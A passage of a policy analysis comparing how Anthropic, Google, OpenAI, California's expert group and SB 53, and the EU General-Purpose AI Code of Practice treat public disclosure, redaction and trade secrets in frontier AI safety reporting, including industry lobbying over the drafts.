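Much of the information from a safety test falls between the two categories. Suppose a developer finds that a certain style of prompt gets past its filter on pathogen questions in 8 of 100 attempts. The failure rate describes a risk and the exact prompt is a vulnerability, but naming the style would help an attacker find the prompt. The group offered no rule for such cases, but it noted that a jailbreak for one model often works on others, so a developer may need to warn its competitors too. Waiting for all of them to fix their models could take a long time.

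The group took a different approach to trade secrets, saying that developers lose little or nothing by publishing what their competitors already know. This principle is modest, since such information would seldom qualify as a trade secret, but it could still help the public learn about practices known mainly within the industry. The group said more sensitive commercial information could go to the government, provided the government keeps it secure. In effect, it answered the trade-secret objection by having developers file information with the government, as SB 1047 had done until August 2024. The final version of that bill relied on redaction instead.

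These passages reflect a disagreement with Google about the effects of disclosure. The group believed that industry norms were so immature that developers could disclose much more "at minimal, if any, cost" to security, trade secrets or innovation. Google thought broad mandates would harm security and innovation for little gain. Neither measured these effects. The index shows how little developers publish but not how publishing more would affect them, and Google's paragraph on disclosure contains no example of a mandate that had helped an attacker.

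The group received over 60 comments on its March draft, with at least a quarter each from industry, academia and civil society. Some commenters wanted it to focus on "more restricted non-public disclosures including via redaction". The group's summary does not name the commenters, so it does not show whether a developer made this request.

Any request to change the passages on vulnerabilities or trade secrets probably had little effect, since California's expert group included no such change in its list of substantive revisions since March. The new material on transparency helped both sides. The group acknowledged the First Amendment objection that a duty to publish can amount to compelled speech, which is useful to opponents of disclosure laws. It also added a discussion of whistleblower protections for people who are not employees.

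### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic welcomed the draft's emphasis on transparency the week it came out, calling transparency a potentially "low-cost, high-impact" way to gather evidence about a new technology. Days earlier, Google had told the White House that broad disclosure mandates did little for the public.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (7 July 2025) proposes legally binding transparency rules for only the largest developers, which could apply at the federal, state or international level. The thresholds might be about $100 million in yearly revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. Each developer would have to publish a safety framework and certify that it was following it. It would also have to publish a system card for each new model, summarizing the tests, their results and the resulting safeguards.

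The company suggested different limits on redaction for the two documents. In the framework, developers could, within reason, redact "sensitive information", a term broad enough to include trade secrets. In the system card, they could redact information that might compromise public safety or the safety and security of the model. Under that wording, trade-secret status alone would not justify redacting a failed test, although it could have under SB 1047. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a system card is only a summary.

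Anthropic accepted a duty to publish and asked for exceptions to it, while trade groups in Sacramento preferred a law that never required developers to disclose trade secrets or security information. As in 2024, Anthropic was asking for a law that matched its own practice, and it said so openly. By then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic argued that a law would stop developers from withdrawing these voluntary disclosures as their models became more powerful.

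| Proposal | Who would receive safety information | What could stay confidential | State laws on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2025 | Deployers and end users, through model cards and technical reports; the home government, through tests | Trade secrets and details useful to competitors or attackers | Overridden by federal law |
| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | A federal office, if the company volunteers | Company information shared with that office | Overridden for participating companies |
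| Anthropic, July 2025 | The public, by law | Sensitive information in frameworks; security and public safety details in system cards | Could contain the same disclosure duty |

Anthropic's proposal was weaker than the Working Group's on verification. As announced, it would rely on developers to certify their own compliance and make it illegal to lie about that compliance. Existing whistleblower laws would protect an employee who reported such a lie. But an employee who saw a serious danger that the framework did not cover might have nothing illegal to report. The Working Group had raised this problem and suggested that lawmakers consider protecting reports about a wider range of risky conduct.

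The company later moved closer to the group's position. Its June 2026 framework (Anthropic, 2026) expressly allowed redactions for trade secrets, but only as necessary and with a note on the nature of each redaction. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted system cards and risk reports and publish a view on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also proposed that a reader of the public version of a risk report should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with access to everything the developer knows. This test would detect misleading summaries as well as excessive redactions, but someone with full access would have to apply it.

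Anthropic also differed from Google and OpenAI on state laws. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 in September, it said it preferred federal rules but that AI's progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". By 2026 it opposed federal preemption unless Congress first passed a law at least as strong as the company's own proposals.

The White House's AI Action Plan did not include the disclosure standards Anthropic wanted, so little changed for companies that preferred voluntary publication. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its March letter, and it praised the sections on safety testing and security. It still listed transparency standards for AI development among the "crucial next steps". The US Chamber of Commerce expressed no such reservation in the opening of its October letter to the White House, where it wrote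 that it "strongly supports" the plan (Richards, 2025).

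## The EU Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025: from draft commitments to summarised publication

The EU's Code of Practice had just reached its third draft in March 2025, when Google complained to the White House about disclosure rules the EU was considering. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, was also a lead author of the California expert group's report. In December 2024 the experts proposed that developers of the most powerful models publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions. The final text of 10 July 2025 calls only for summaries, and only where publication is necessary to deal with severe risks. Over the same months, the EU AI Office gained a clearer right to the full documents. California's SB 1047 had been amended in the opposite direction in August 2024, giving the public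 redacted documents but removing the proposed state office that would have received complete ones.

### What the AI Act requires and what Article 78 protects

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request. The developer must also give some information to "downstream" companies that build products on the model. Article 55 further requires developers of the most powerful models, which the act calls models "with systemic risk", to assess and reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

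Companies that sign the voluntary Code can show compliance by following it, which reduces their administrative work and gives them more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that do not sign must find another way to show the AI Office that they comply. The Code does not treat adherence as "conclusive evidence" of compliance, even for signatories.

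Neither article requires developers to publish their risk assessments. The only document that Article 53 requires them to publish is a summary of the content used for training. Throughout the drafting, developers therefore made the legal argument that a code explaining the act should not add publication duties that legislators had left out. The chairs answered in the December draft that the science of assessing these risks was still young, and that outside researchers needed information to help with it.

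Article 78 protects the information that companies give regulators. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) explains to developers, in a note on the Code's transparency section, that anyone who receives the documentation must respect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, and must secure the material against cyberattack. Under Article 53, this protection extends to trade secrets, and a recital in the final safety chapter applies it to everything that signatories send the AI Office under that chapter. Developers therefore have little justification for withholding documents or removing trade secrets from them.

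This is similar to the public-records exemption in SB 1047, but it places a duty on the people who hold the information. A journalist can still request a filing under the EU's separate rules on access to documents. Those rules let the Commission refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The Commission would probably refuse a request for a detailed model report.

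Article 78 already required regulators to keep the documents they received confidential, so developers had more to gain by arguing about what they would have to publish and how much detail they would have to record.

### How the duty to publish shrank

The November 2024 draft already required different disclosures for different audiences. Developers would give technical documentation to the AI Office, national authorities and downstream companies, according to DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that they would also publish an acceptable use policy, which tells users what they may do with a model. The draft's plan for model reports seems to have met more resistance, judging by what the chairs wrote a month later.

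Under the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released on 19 December 2024, developers would publish at least their safety frameworks and model reports "or similar documents", such as system cards. They could redact information if publishing it would substantially increase systemic risk, for example by showing how to defeat a safeguard. They could also redact sensitive commercial information, but only if revealing it would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit".

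Under an unusual condition in the December draft, a developer that wanted to hide a failed safety test for commercial reasons would have had to weigh the cost of disclosure against the value of the result to everyone else. The developer would have done the weighing itself, at least at first, but an official could have challenged the outcome. SB 1047, by contrast, let a developer redact a trade secret whenever this was reasonably necessary to protect it, regardless of how much the public would have gained from disclosure.

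The chairs said they revised this commitment after "provider feedback" that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the act. They "eased disclosure requirements" by allowing commercial redactions and accepting system cards as substitutes. This is better evidence of influence than the California staff's phrase "opposition concerns" because the chairs attributed the request to companies subject to the rules and described the resulting changes, although they did not name any of the companies.

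The December draft also proposed publication deadlines as "key performance indicators" for measuring compliance. Developers would publish a new framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and a model report within five days of the model's release. In March 2025 the chairs dropped all such indicators from the Code, and the final measure on publication contains no deadline.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) made a larger change, dropping any mention of frameworks or model reports from its commitment on public transparency. Developers would instead publish "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks", and only where this was necessary for assessing and mitigating those risks. A separate measure would fill in the details. In their opening statement, the chairs described the revision mainly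 as an effort to streamline, clarify and simplify the Code.

Measure 10.2 of the final safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, has the same condition. Signatories must publish "a summarised version of their Framework and Model Report(s)", along with updates, "[i]f and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave material out of the summary if publishing it would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report must contain at least "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories need not publish anything about a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under the Code's criteria.

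| Text | For the public | For regulators or downstream companies | Grounds for withholding from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Model reports; acceptable use policy | Technical documentation | The chairs added commercial sensitivity in the next draft |
| December 2024 | Framework; model reports or system cards | Full framework and a model report to the AI Office; documentation to authorities on request and, in part, to downstream companies | Substantially higher systemic risk; commercial harm out of proportion to the benefit for society |
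| March 2025 | Information on systemic risks, where necessary | Model report to the AI Office; documentation form to the AI Office on request and, in part, to downstream companies | Left to a separate measure |
| July 2025 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Full framework and model report to the AI Office; documentation form as in March | Weaker safeguards; sensitive commercial information |

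Under the final measure, developers no longer have to weigh commercial harm against the benefit to society, and the text does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary. The developer will make the first judgment, and could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and can deal with the risk alone. An official could reply that outside researchers and downstream companies also need information to help reduce risks. The chapter's recitals favour the official, since the measures are to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But Measure 10.2 does not require developers to explain why they published nothing or to disclose that they removed a passage. SB 53, by contrast, requires developers to publish the framework itself and justify their redactions.

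For model reports, the loss since the December draft is smaller than it looks, because that draft already accepted a system card, which is a kind of summary. The loss is greater for the framework, because the draft offered no substitute for it. Readers would have seen the developer's own document with gaps in it and could have asked about them.

### What the AI Office receives

The final text, from July, is stricter about the regulator's copy than the December draft. In December, the chairs asked for an "unredacted" framework but did not specify that the model report had to be unredacted. The July text requires both in full, except where national security law requires redactions to the model report. That exception could matter to American developers if the US government classifies the results of a test.

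A model report under the Code contains a lot of information that competitors would want. The developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions they would stop being so. It must describe all its security measures and the limits of its safety measures. It must also outline the techniques and assets it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The Code lists a summary of a new architecture that makes training much more efficient as an example of what the AI Office may need to know. None of the American texts requires a company to disclose as much about its plans, and it is hard to imagine developers agreeing to this without Article 78.

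The imaginary developer whose cap on network traffic fails at a backup server would give the AI Office a description of the cap and of how it meets the developer's security goal. It might also provide the outside firm's report on the break-in test, if the firm's confidentiality agreement allowed that. A published summary could say that the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold its model weights, without disclosing that it omits the failed test.

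The AI Office may also have to wait for the full report, which a developer acting in good faith can deliver up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. In December, developers had told the chairs they feared they might eventually have to wait for approval after filing a report, and the chairs confirmed that the report was due at release, not before.

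### A shorter documentation form

The technical documentation under Article 53 attracted less public attention than the model reports, but the chairs cut it considerably. The December draft contained a long table of items, many intended only for the AI Office and national authorities, including the owners and locations of the computers used for training, their energy sources and the resulting emissions. Developers would also have recorded which companies managed the data labellers, how many workers those companies used and where, what share of the data came from each source, and how they handled copyrighted material.

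In March the chairs replaced the table with the Model Documentation Form, which includes none of those items. The form covers the amount of energy and computation used in training, the types and sources of data, and short descriptions of the developer's methods, with recommended lengths of up to 300 words. The chairs called this shorter form "user-friendly". The missing items were never meant for publication, and Article 78 would have kept them confidential. Developers no longer have to record them for the Code, so officials lost that information.

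The March draft also narrowed officials' access to the remaining documentation. The December draft had let national authorities request it from the developer, but the March draft requires them to go through the AI Office, which must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and may ask only for items "strictly necessary" for its own task or theirs. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that requests under the final Code must also state their legal basis.

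Downstream companies do not have to show that kind of necessity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they normally receive their part of the documentation within 14 days. The March form applied Article 78's protections to them as well, which is useful to a developer whose customers might also be its competitors. The public has no right to see any of the form. In the drafts, the chairs encouraged developers to consider publishing parts of it, and the final chapter still only recommends this.

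### What companies asked for

The chairs counted 354 responses to their survey on the November draft and 336 on the December draft. They summarised some of the criticism without attributing it, so the best evidence of what individual organisations wanted comes from papers that became public in other ways.

One of these, the *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, is in the German parliament's lobby register. It has no date or named author. It describes the December draft as current and the final Code as expected by April, so it was probably written between 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, when the next draft came out. The concern it expresses for carmakers, banks and insurers that adapt models would fit a broad business association, but a technology company seeking allies could also have written it.

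Secrecy was a main theme of the paper, which argued that disclosing exact parameter counts (the number of values a model learns in training) and details of training infrastructure would create security vulnerabilities. It called public transparency "excessive" and said that compulsory outside risk assessments might expose "sensitive IP". It also said that details of data licences and data processing could reveal trade secrets, and that the separate public summary of training data would "jeopardize confidential business data and trade secrets".

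Some of these requests closely match later changes. One was for "bands or categories" in place of exact parameter counts, and the March form includes eight ranges, from under 500 million parameters to over a trillion. The form also requires the total, which can be rounded to two significant digits. The purpose was probably to give downstream companies the range and officials the rounded figure, which would be a partial concession. Performance indicators also drew an objection, and the chairs removed them.

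The most important match concerns publication. The paper recommends that transparency duties be "proportionate, necessary and bound to an explicit objective in the AI Act". In March the chairs made publication depend on whether it was necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which is the objective of Article 55. The resemblance is close, but it is weaker evidence than the ranges because necessity and proportionality are standard tests in EU law, and the December draft already listed both among the chairs' drafting principles. The chairs may never have seen this paper, which could have been meant for German officials. They could also have been responding to other companies, if any sent them the same request.

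Other requests failed, at least in part. The final Code still calls for outside evaluators to test the most powerful models, and a developer that uses none must show that it qualifies for an exception. Despite a complaint about reports every six months, developers must still update the AI Office that often on their most capable models, although the Code now has several exceptions.

Most of what is known about the large developers' own papers comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl published at the end of April 2025. In a confidential paper, Meta called the December draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft sent papers to EU member states asking, in identical wording, for the chairs to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk to assess. The March draft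 did so. Both companies also complained that the copyright rules would reverse the burden of proof.

This is good evidence of coordination between two competitors, and fairly good evidence that they succeeded on discrimination. But none of the passages the investigators quote from these papers is about trade secrets or the publication of safety documents. The chairs' own note on "provider feedback" is more informative on that subject.

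Industry groups kept pressing for changes after March. Twelve digital associations called the third draft "encouraging" but insufficient, and its reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. When the final version appeared, CCIA's European branch still called it too prescriptive and said it went beyond the act. Its spokesman acknowledged that the safety measures had become simpler, and the specific complaints Andrews reported from him were about copyright.

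### Access to the drafters

Besides making written submissions, developers had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before any draft was public, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their investigation on interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous, and on lobbying papers they had obtained. They reported that 15 US companies were invited to the developers' workshops, nearly half of all invitees. About 350 other organisations, including rights groups, academics and smaller businesses, could not attend. Sources said these organisations did not receive the minutes either, despite a promise to share them.

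In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them. They could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the March draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said organisers told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

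The investigators also examined the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had large technology companies as paying members. Sources said the consultants summarised or reviewed participants' written input, which would have given the consultants some influence over what the chairs noticed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but might be politically problematic.

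The Commission and the AI Office had not answered the investigators' questions by publication. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, and the other two consultancies did not respond. The chairs had openly listed the workshops in their drafts, alongside the surveys, the working groups and their meetings with member states and the European Parliament. They also said that the AI Office had chosen them partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests.

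Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right by headcount, since nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. But developers in workshops could explain to a chair why a clause was unworkable and answer the chair's questions, which participants could not do with an emoji. There was also a practical case for these meetings, because the companies knew how their models were tested and could refuse to sign. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which civil society got a place that the act did not guarantee and developers got direct access.

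Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and its investigators chose which passages of the lobbying papers to quote. Their detailed account of the workshops comes from several participants, but it shows only unequal access, not what anyone said about Measure 10.2. The same limitation applies to a later article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, in which Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

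### Pressure for more disclosure

Rights groups, authors and members of the European Parliament also lobbied, with less access but some public influence. In March 2025, Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025), who had negotiated the AI Act for the Parliament and the member states, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They urged her to reject any Code that failed to protect society against systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy.

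On 25 June, more than 40 academics and civil society organisations, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* reported their warning that the major developers had "drastically scaled back transparency" and the rigour of their safety tests when releasing models. If they were right, companies were already publishing less voluntarily, and a duty to publish in the Code would have required more than they were doing.

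The sharpest dispute came in the last ten days. The Commission held workshops on 2 and 3 July to present the final Code. The European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025) reports that on 4 July authors' and civil rights organisations urged Virkkunen to restore the public transparency provisions, because a Commission presentation indicated that they would disappear. In another statement, a coalition of civil society groups and academics argued that publishing risk-management documents was fully in line with the AI Act, directly answering the developers' main legal objection. MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) said their complaint was about measures that the final version had "limited".

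By 9 July a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament had sent the Commission written questions. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, quotes their objection to the "last-minute removal" of key areas such as public transparency. They also asked why the Parliament had not been consulted when, according to Andrews, most developers had received the full text.

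The Code that appeared the next day did contain a measure on public transparency. Either the Commission and the chairs restored something after the protests, or the critics were describing the reduction to conditional summaries as a removal. The public documents fit both explanations. If, as the critics said, developers saw the full final text before the Parliament did, they could object to particular words when almost nobody else could.

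Brando Benifei, who had joined in the questions, then became more conciliatory. He told Andrews that developers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for not upholding the Code. He and Michael McNamara, another questioner, also welcomed the final text as co-chairs of the Parliament's working group on the AI Act. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they said that it struck a balance between industry and civil society, including on transparency, despite heavy lobbying. The published text may have reassured them. They also wanted companies to sign it, and continuing to call it a failure would not have helped.

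Virkkunen herself appealed to the companies on publication day, saying that AI stakeholders had co-designed the Code and that it was "aligned with their needs".

### The training-data summary

The training-data summary is a separate document, which Article 53 requires developers to publish whether or not they sign the Code. The AI Office had to supply a template, which the European Commission planned to adopt in the second quarter of 2025 after discussing it with member states and the Parliament. The trade-secret argument was stronger here than for safety documents, because the choice and mix of training data have obvious commercial value and Article 78 cannot protect what developers must publish. But a detailed list could also expose copyright infringement, which gives developers a reason for secrecy unrelated to competitors. Nina George of the European Writers' Council told the campaign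 group Corporate Europe Observatory that without "full title-by-title transparency" authors could neither file complaints nor check whether developers respected their refusals. The group had found through a magazine's search tool that two of its own books were in a pirated collection used to train a Meta model. The template, which the Commission published on 24 July 2025, requires developers to name their main datasets and the web domains from which they collected the most material, but not to list individual works.

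### Who signed

A day after the Code came out, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records that by 30 July, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI had committed to it and Meta had refused. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, IBM and Cohere. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on documentation and copyright.

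Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act, and the company had made the same objections to the December draft. Confidentiality was not among the main reasons it gave. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, which the Commission could enforce against developers from August 2026. But the act does not require developers to publish a framework or a model report, so by not signing, Meta avoided even the Code's conditional duty to publish summaries.

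Google signed the code despite raising concerns about secrecy. When announcing the decision, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, listed requirements that expose trade secrets among the things that could slow AI development in Europe, but he did not identify any such requirement. Measure 10.2 lets signatories remove sensitive commercial information from anything they publish, so his concern applies more naturally to the reports sent to the AI Office, where Google would have to rely on Article 78 to keep them confidential.

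## SB 53 in 2025: what developers must publish

In July 2025, while AI companies were deciding whether to sign the EU Code, California legislators were working on stricter disclosure requirements. Senator Wiener's SB 53 mainly required the largest developers to tell the public how they assess and reduce severe risks. It set no standard for how safe a model had to be and left out SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm, so lobbyists had good reason to concentrate on the wording of the disclosure rules.

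Trade groups wrote their main objections to SB 53 in response to the text of 8 July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out amendments requiring more disclosure, which Wiener accepted at a hearing on 16 July. Assembly floor amendments on 5 September then cut back the disclosure rules. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) lists no later amendment, so Newsom signed the 5 September wording on 29 September.

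### From "specific detail" to "approaches"

The July version of SB 53 and the enacted law each list ten subjects for the safety framework, though the lists differ. The July version would have required a developer to describe these subjects "in specific detail", while the enacted law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The rules for model reports changed more.

| Subject | Committee text, July | Text of 5 September, as enacted |
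|---|---|---|
| Tests (framework) | Testing procedures, and how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | How the developer approaches defining and assessing danger thresholds |
| Safeguards (framework) | What they are and how the developer checks that they work | How the developer approaches applying them and reviewing whether they are adequate |
| Shutdown (framework) | Whether the developer can promptly shut down copies of models it controls | Not listed |
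| Test results (model report) | The results, and why the evidence leads to them | Summaries of the assessments and their results |
| Thresholds reached (model report) | Whether the model reached one, and what the developer did | Not listed |
| Outside testers (model report) | Length and extent of access, independence, and limits on their work or on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement, in summary |
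| Decision to release (model report) | The reasoning, the process and the limitations of the assessments | Not listed |

A developer might find that one style of prompt got past its filter on pathogen questions in 8 of 100 attempts. Under the July text of SB 53, the developer would have had to include that result in its model report, along with what it concluded from the result and why it released the model anyway. If an outside firm had run the test, the developer would also have had to disclose how long the firm had the model and whether its contract stopped it from talking to officials. Under the enacted law, the developer could write that it tested the filter with outside help and found that it blocked most attempts.

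The law still covers some of what the table marks as "not listed". For example, a summary of results that didn't mention that a model had crossed a danger threshold could be materially misleading, which the law forbids. The July text would have removed any doubt about whether developers had to disclose this. Committee staff had pointed to two voluntary disclosures as examples to follow. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reported that its o3 and o4-mini models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Staff argued that if developers published their thresholds, outside experts could test the models against them and check the companies' claims.

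Some of the wording became stricter. The July text required developers to "implement" their frameworks, and the enacted law added a duty to "comply with" them. Developers must review the framework every year, and it must cover two new subjects, internal governance and the use of national and international standards. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less do not need a framework, but they must still publish a basic report on each new model. The report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but nothing about risk.

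Companies have a reason to be vague because they must keep the promises they publish but have leeway in how precisely they describe them. A developer that promises to repeat a test every month breaks the law if it skips a month, but a violation is much harder to establish if it promises only "regular testing." The July text would have required auditors, starting in 2030, to point out passages too unclear to check.

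Legislators may not have noticed how much the bill's disclosure requirements had shrunk. Before the Senate's final vote, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses still told senators in *SB 53* (2025) that large developers would publish "detailed transparency reports" and disclose capability thresholds in them. It also reprinted a letter in which the bill's sponsors cited by number, and defended, a paragraph on explaining release decisions. In the final text, the paragraph with that number instead lets developers put their disclosures in a system card.

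### What the trade groups asked for

CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA set out their requests in a joint letter of 12 July. Chamber of Progress wrote separately. The table lists the requests that affect published documents.

| Request in July | Result in the enacted law |
|---|---|
| Stop requiring "detail" and allow "a level of generality" | Granted |
| Replace the new model report with existing model cards and high-level summaries | Mostly granted; the report is still compulsory, but summaries in a model card satisfy it |
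| Widen redactions to "other confidential or proprietary information" | Refused |
| Chamber of Progress: objection to justifying redactions | Refused |
| Punish false statements only if intentional, or at least reckless | Partly granted; the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith |
| Allow at least 60 days to correct a violation | Refused; a 30-day period for first minor violations, added in July, also disappeared |
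| Cover dangerous models whatever the size of the developer | Refused; the revenue threshold rose |

Of the coalition's requests, the one about model cards most closely matches the enacted law. The coalition wanted the bill to require only "a high-level summary of evaluations and the involvement of third-party assessments". The law requires developers to summarize the assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It drops nearly everything else that the July text required about testers. In September the three groups thanked legislators for this change and for requiring less detail in frameworks.

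However, a drafter looking for a shorter model report could also have started from Anthropic's proposal of 7 July, which called for summaries in system cards. Committee staff had read the proposal, since they cited it as a precedent for a $100 million revenue threshold.

The groups lost on redaction, but in September they still wanted the law to exempt trade secrets, cybersecurity details and other proprietary information from disclosure altogether. An exemption would let a developer leave out a passage without telling the public, whereas a redaction shows that something was removed and gives a reason.

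### The bank and its cameras

The coalition's best-known argument was against requiring developers to describe their cybersecurity practices in detail. The groups wrote that this was "almost akin" to a bank posting online a plan of its security cameras, its guards' protocols and how often it empties the vault. They cited the Working Group's caution about publishing concrete vulnerabilities.

A thief needs only one way in, and a developer cannot take back model weights once someone has copied them. Details that look harmless separately may be useful together. An attacker could work out whom to target and when from the number of approvals needed for a copy, the software that enforces the rule and the schedule of security tests. If the law relies on redaction, the company must find every dangerous sentence before it publishes, often in the rush before a release, and it cannot withdraw a sentence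 it misjudged. Requiring only a general description leaves room for far fewer such mistakes.

The coalition's second objection was that methods for testing and controlling models change quickly, and a developer should not be stuck with a safeguard just because it once described that safeguard in a public document. Chamber of Progress wrote that publishing so much detail would erode a developer's competitive edge and expose it to legal and reputational trouble over speculative harms.

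The sponsors' side, with the Secure AI Project leading its written arguments, began by noting that developers had warned their own systems could pose serious risks. The developers were managing those risks but had no duty to tell the public how. SB 53 let each company choose its own methods and required it to explain them. The sponsors called the bill's demands "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". If publishing safety plans and test results were as dangerous as the bank comparison implied, the companies would have been running that risk for years.

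They also argued specifically for detail, quoting the Working Group's point that people may take a developer's pre-release tests as an assurance that the model is safe. Readers can judge that assurance only if they know what the tests were and how the tests could have missed something. Committee staff added the Working Group's example of the tobacco companies, which knew from their own research that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it.

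SB 53 already allowed developers to redact sensitive security details from the documents they had to publish. It also protected commercial secrets. At the hearing on 11 September, Senator Scott Wiener said, "If they have a trade secret, they're allowed to redact it" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025).

The bank comparison would have been a good reason to soften only the cybersecurity passage. Testing procedures are a harder case, because a precise account of how a developer tests its filters could help someone defeat them. But the comparison does not justify removing the facts about outside testers, since burglars gain nothing from knowing how long a bank's inspector spent in the building, who paid him and whether he was free to publish what he found. The July text also addressed the worry about being stuck with old methods, because it let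 a developer change its framework at any time if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The redaction clause

Legislators loosened the bill's disclosure duties but barely changed its redaction clause. Under the enacted version, a developer may redact what is "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets", its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in whatever it publishes, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the redacted information for five years. The July clause differs only in applying to a "large developer" rather than to every frontier developer.

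SB 53's redaction clause is stricter than SB 1047's in two ways. SB 1047 allowed any redaction that was "reasonably necessary" and did not require developers to explain their redactions. SB 53 names cybersecurity and national security as separate grounds, but SB 1047's public safety ground would have covered much of the same material.

The coalition wanted to add the phrase "other confidential or proprietary information", which would have let developers redact almost anything they had not already made public. A court can test whether something is a trade secret. Companies could call plenty of information confidential that would fail that test, such as an embarrassing memo about a rushed release or contract terms that stop a tester from publishing.

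Chamber of Progress made the narrower complaint that even describing a redaction could reveal business strategies or weaknesses. This has some merit, because an attacker who reads that a developer withheld the results of a break-in test for cybersecurity reasons learns that there were results worth withholding. But the clause lets the developer say less when an explanation would itself do harm, and Chamber of Progress did not mention that limit in the part of its letter that staff reprinted.

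Looser disclosure wording weakened the duty to justify redactions, because developers only need to redact what they would otherwise have to publish. The July text would have required a developer that caps outgoing network traffic to describe its protections in specific detail, redact the dangerous parts and justify each redaction. The enacted law lets that developer write that it "limits and monitors transfers of model weights", which describes its approach and leaves nothing to redact or justify. The trade groups failed to remove the justification duty, but the looser wording they obtained lets developers avoid it much of the time.

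### Who can read the unredacted copy

The enacted law gives no one a right to read the information that a developer has removed and stored. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full framework on request. The July text of SB 53 would not have given officials that right, but it would have given auditors access to everything they reasonably needed.

Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. The office could perhaps obtain the stored, unredacted copy during an investigation or lawsuit, if its general powers allow this and someone first suspects that a redaction was improper. An employee might report it. Otherwise, the main clue would be the developer's own note about what it removed.

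Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, expected consumers to use the new disclosures as evidence in civil lawsuits over unfair or deceptive business practices. A plaintiff might ask the court for the unredacted text, and the five-year rule would at least make it likely that the text still existed.

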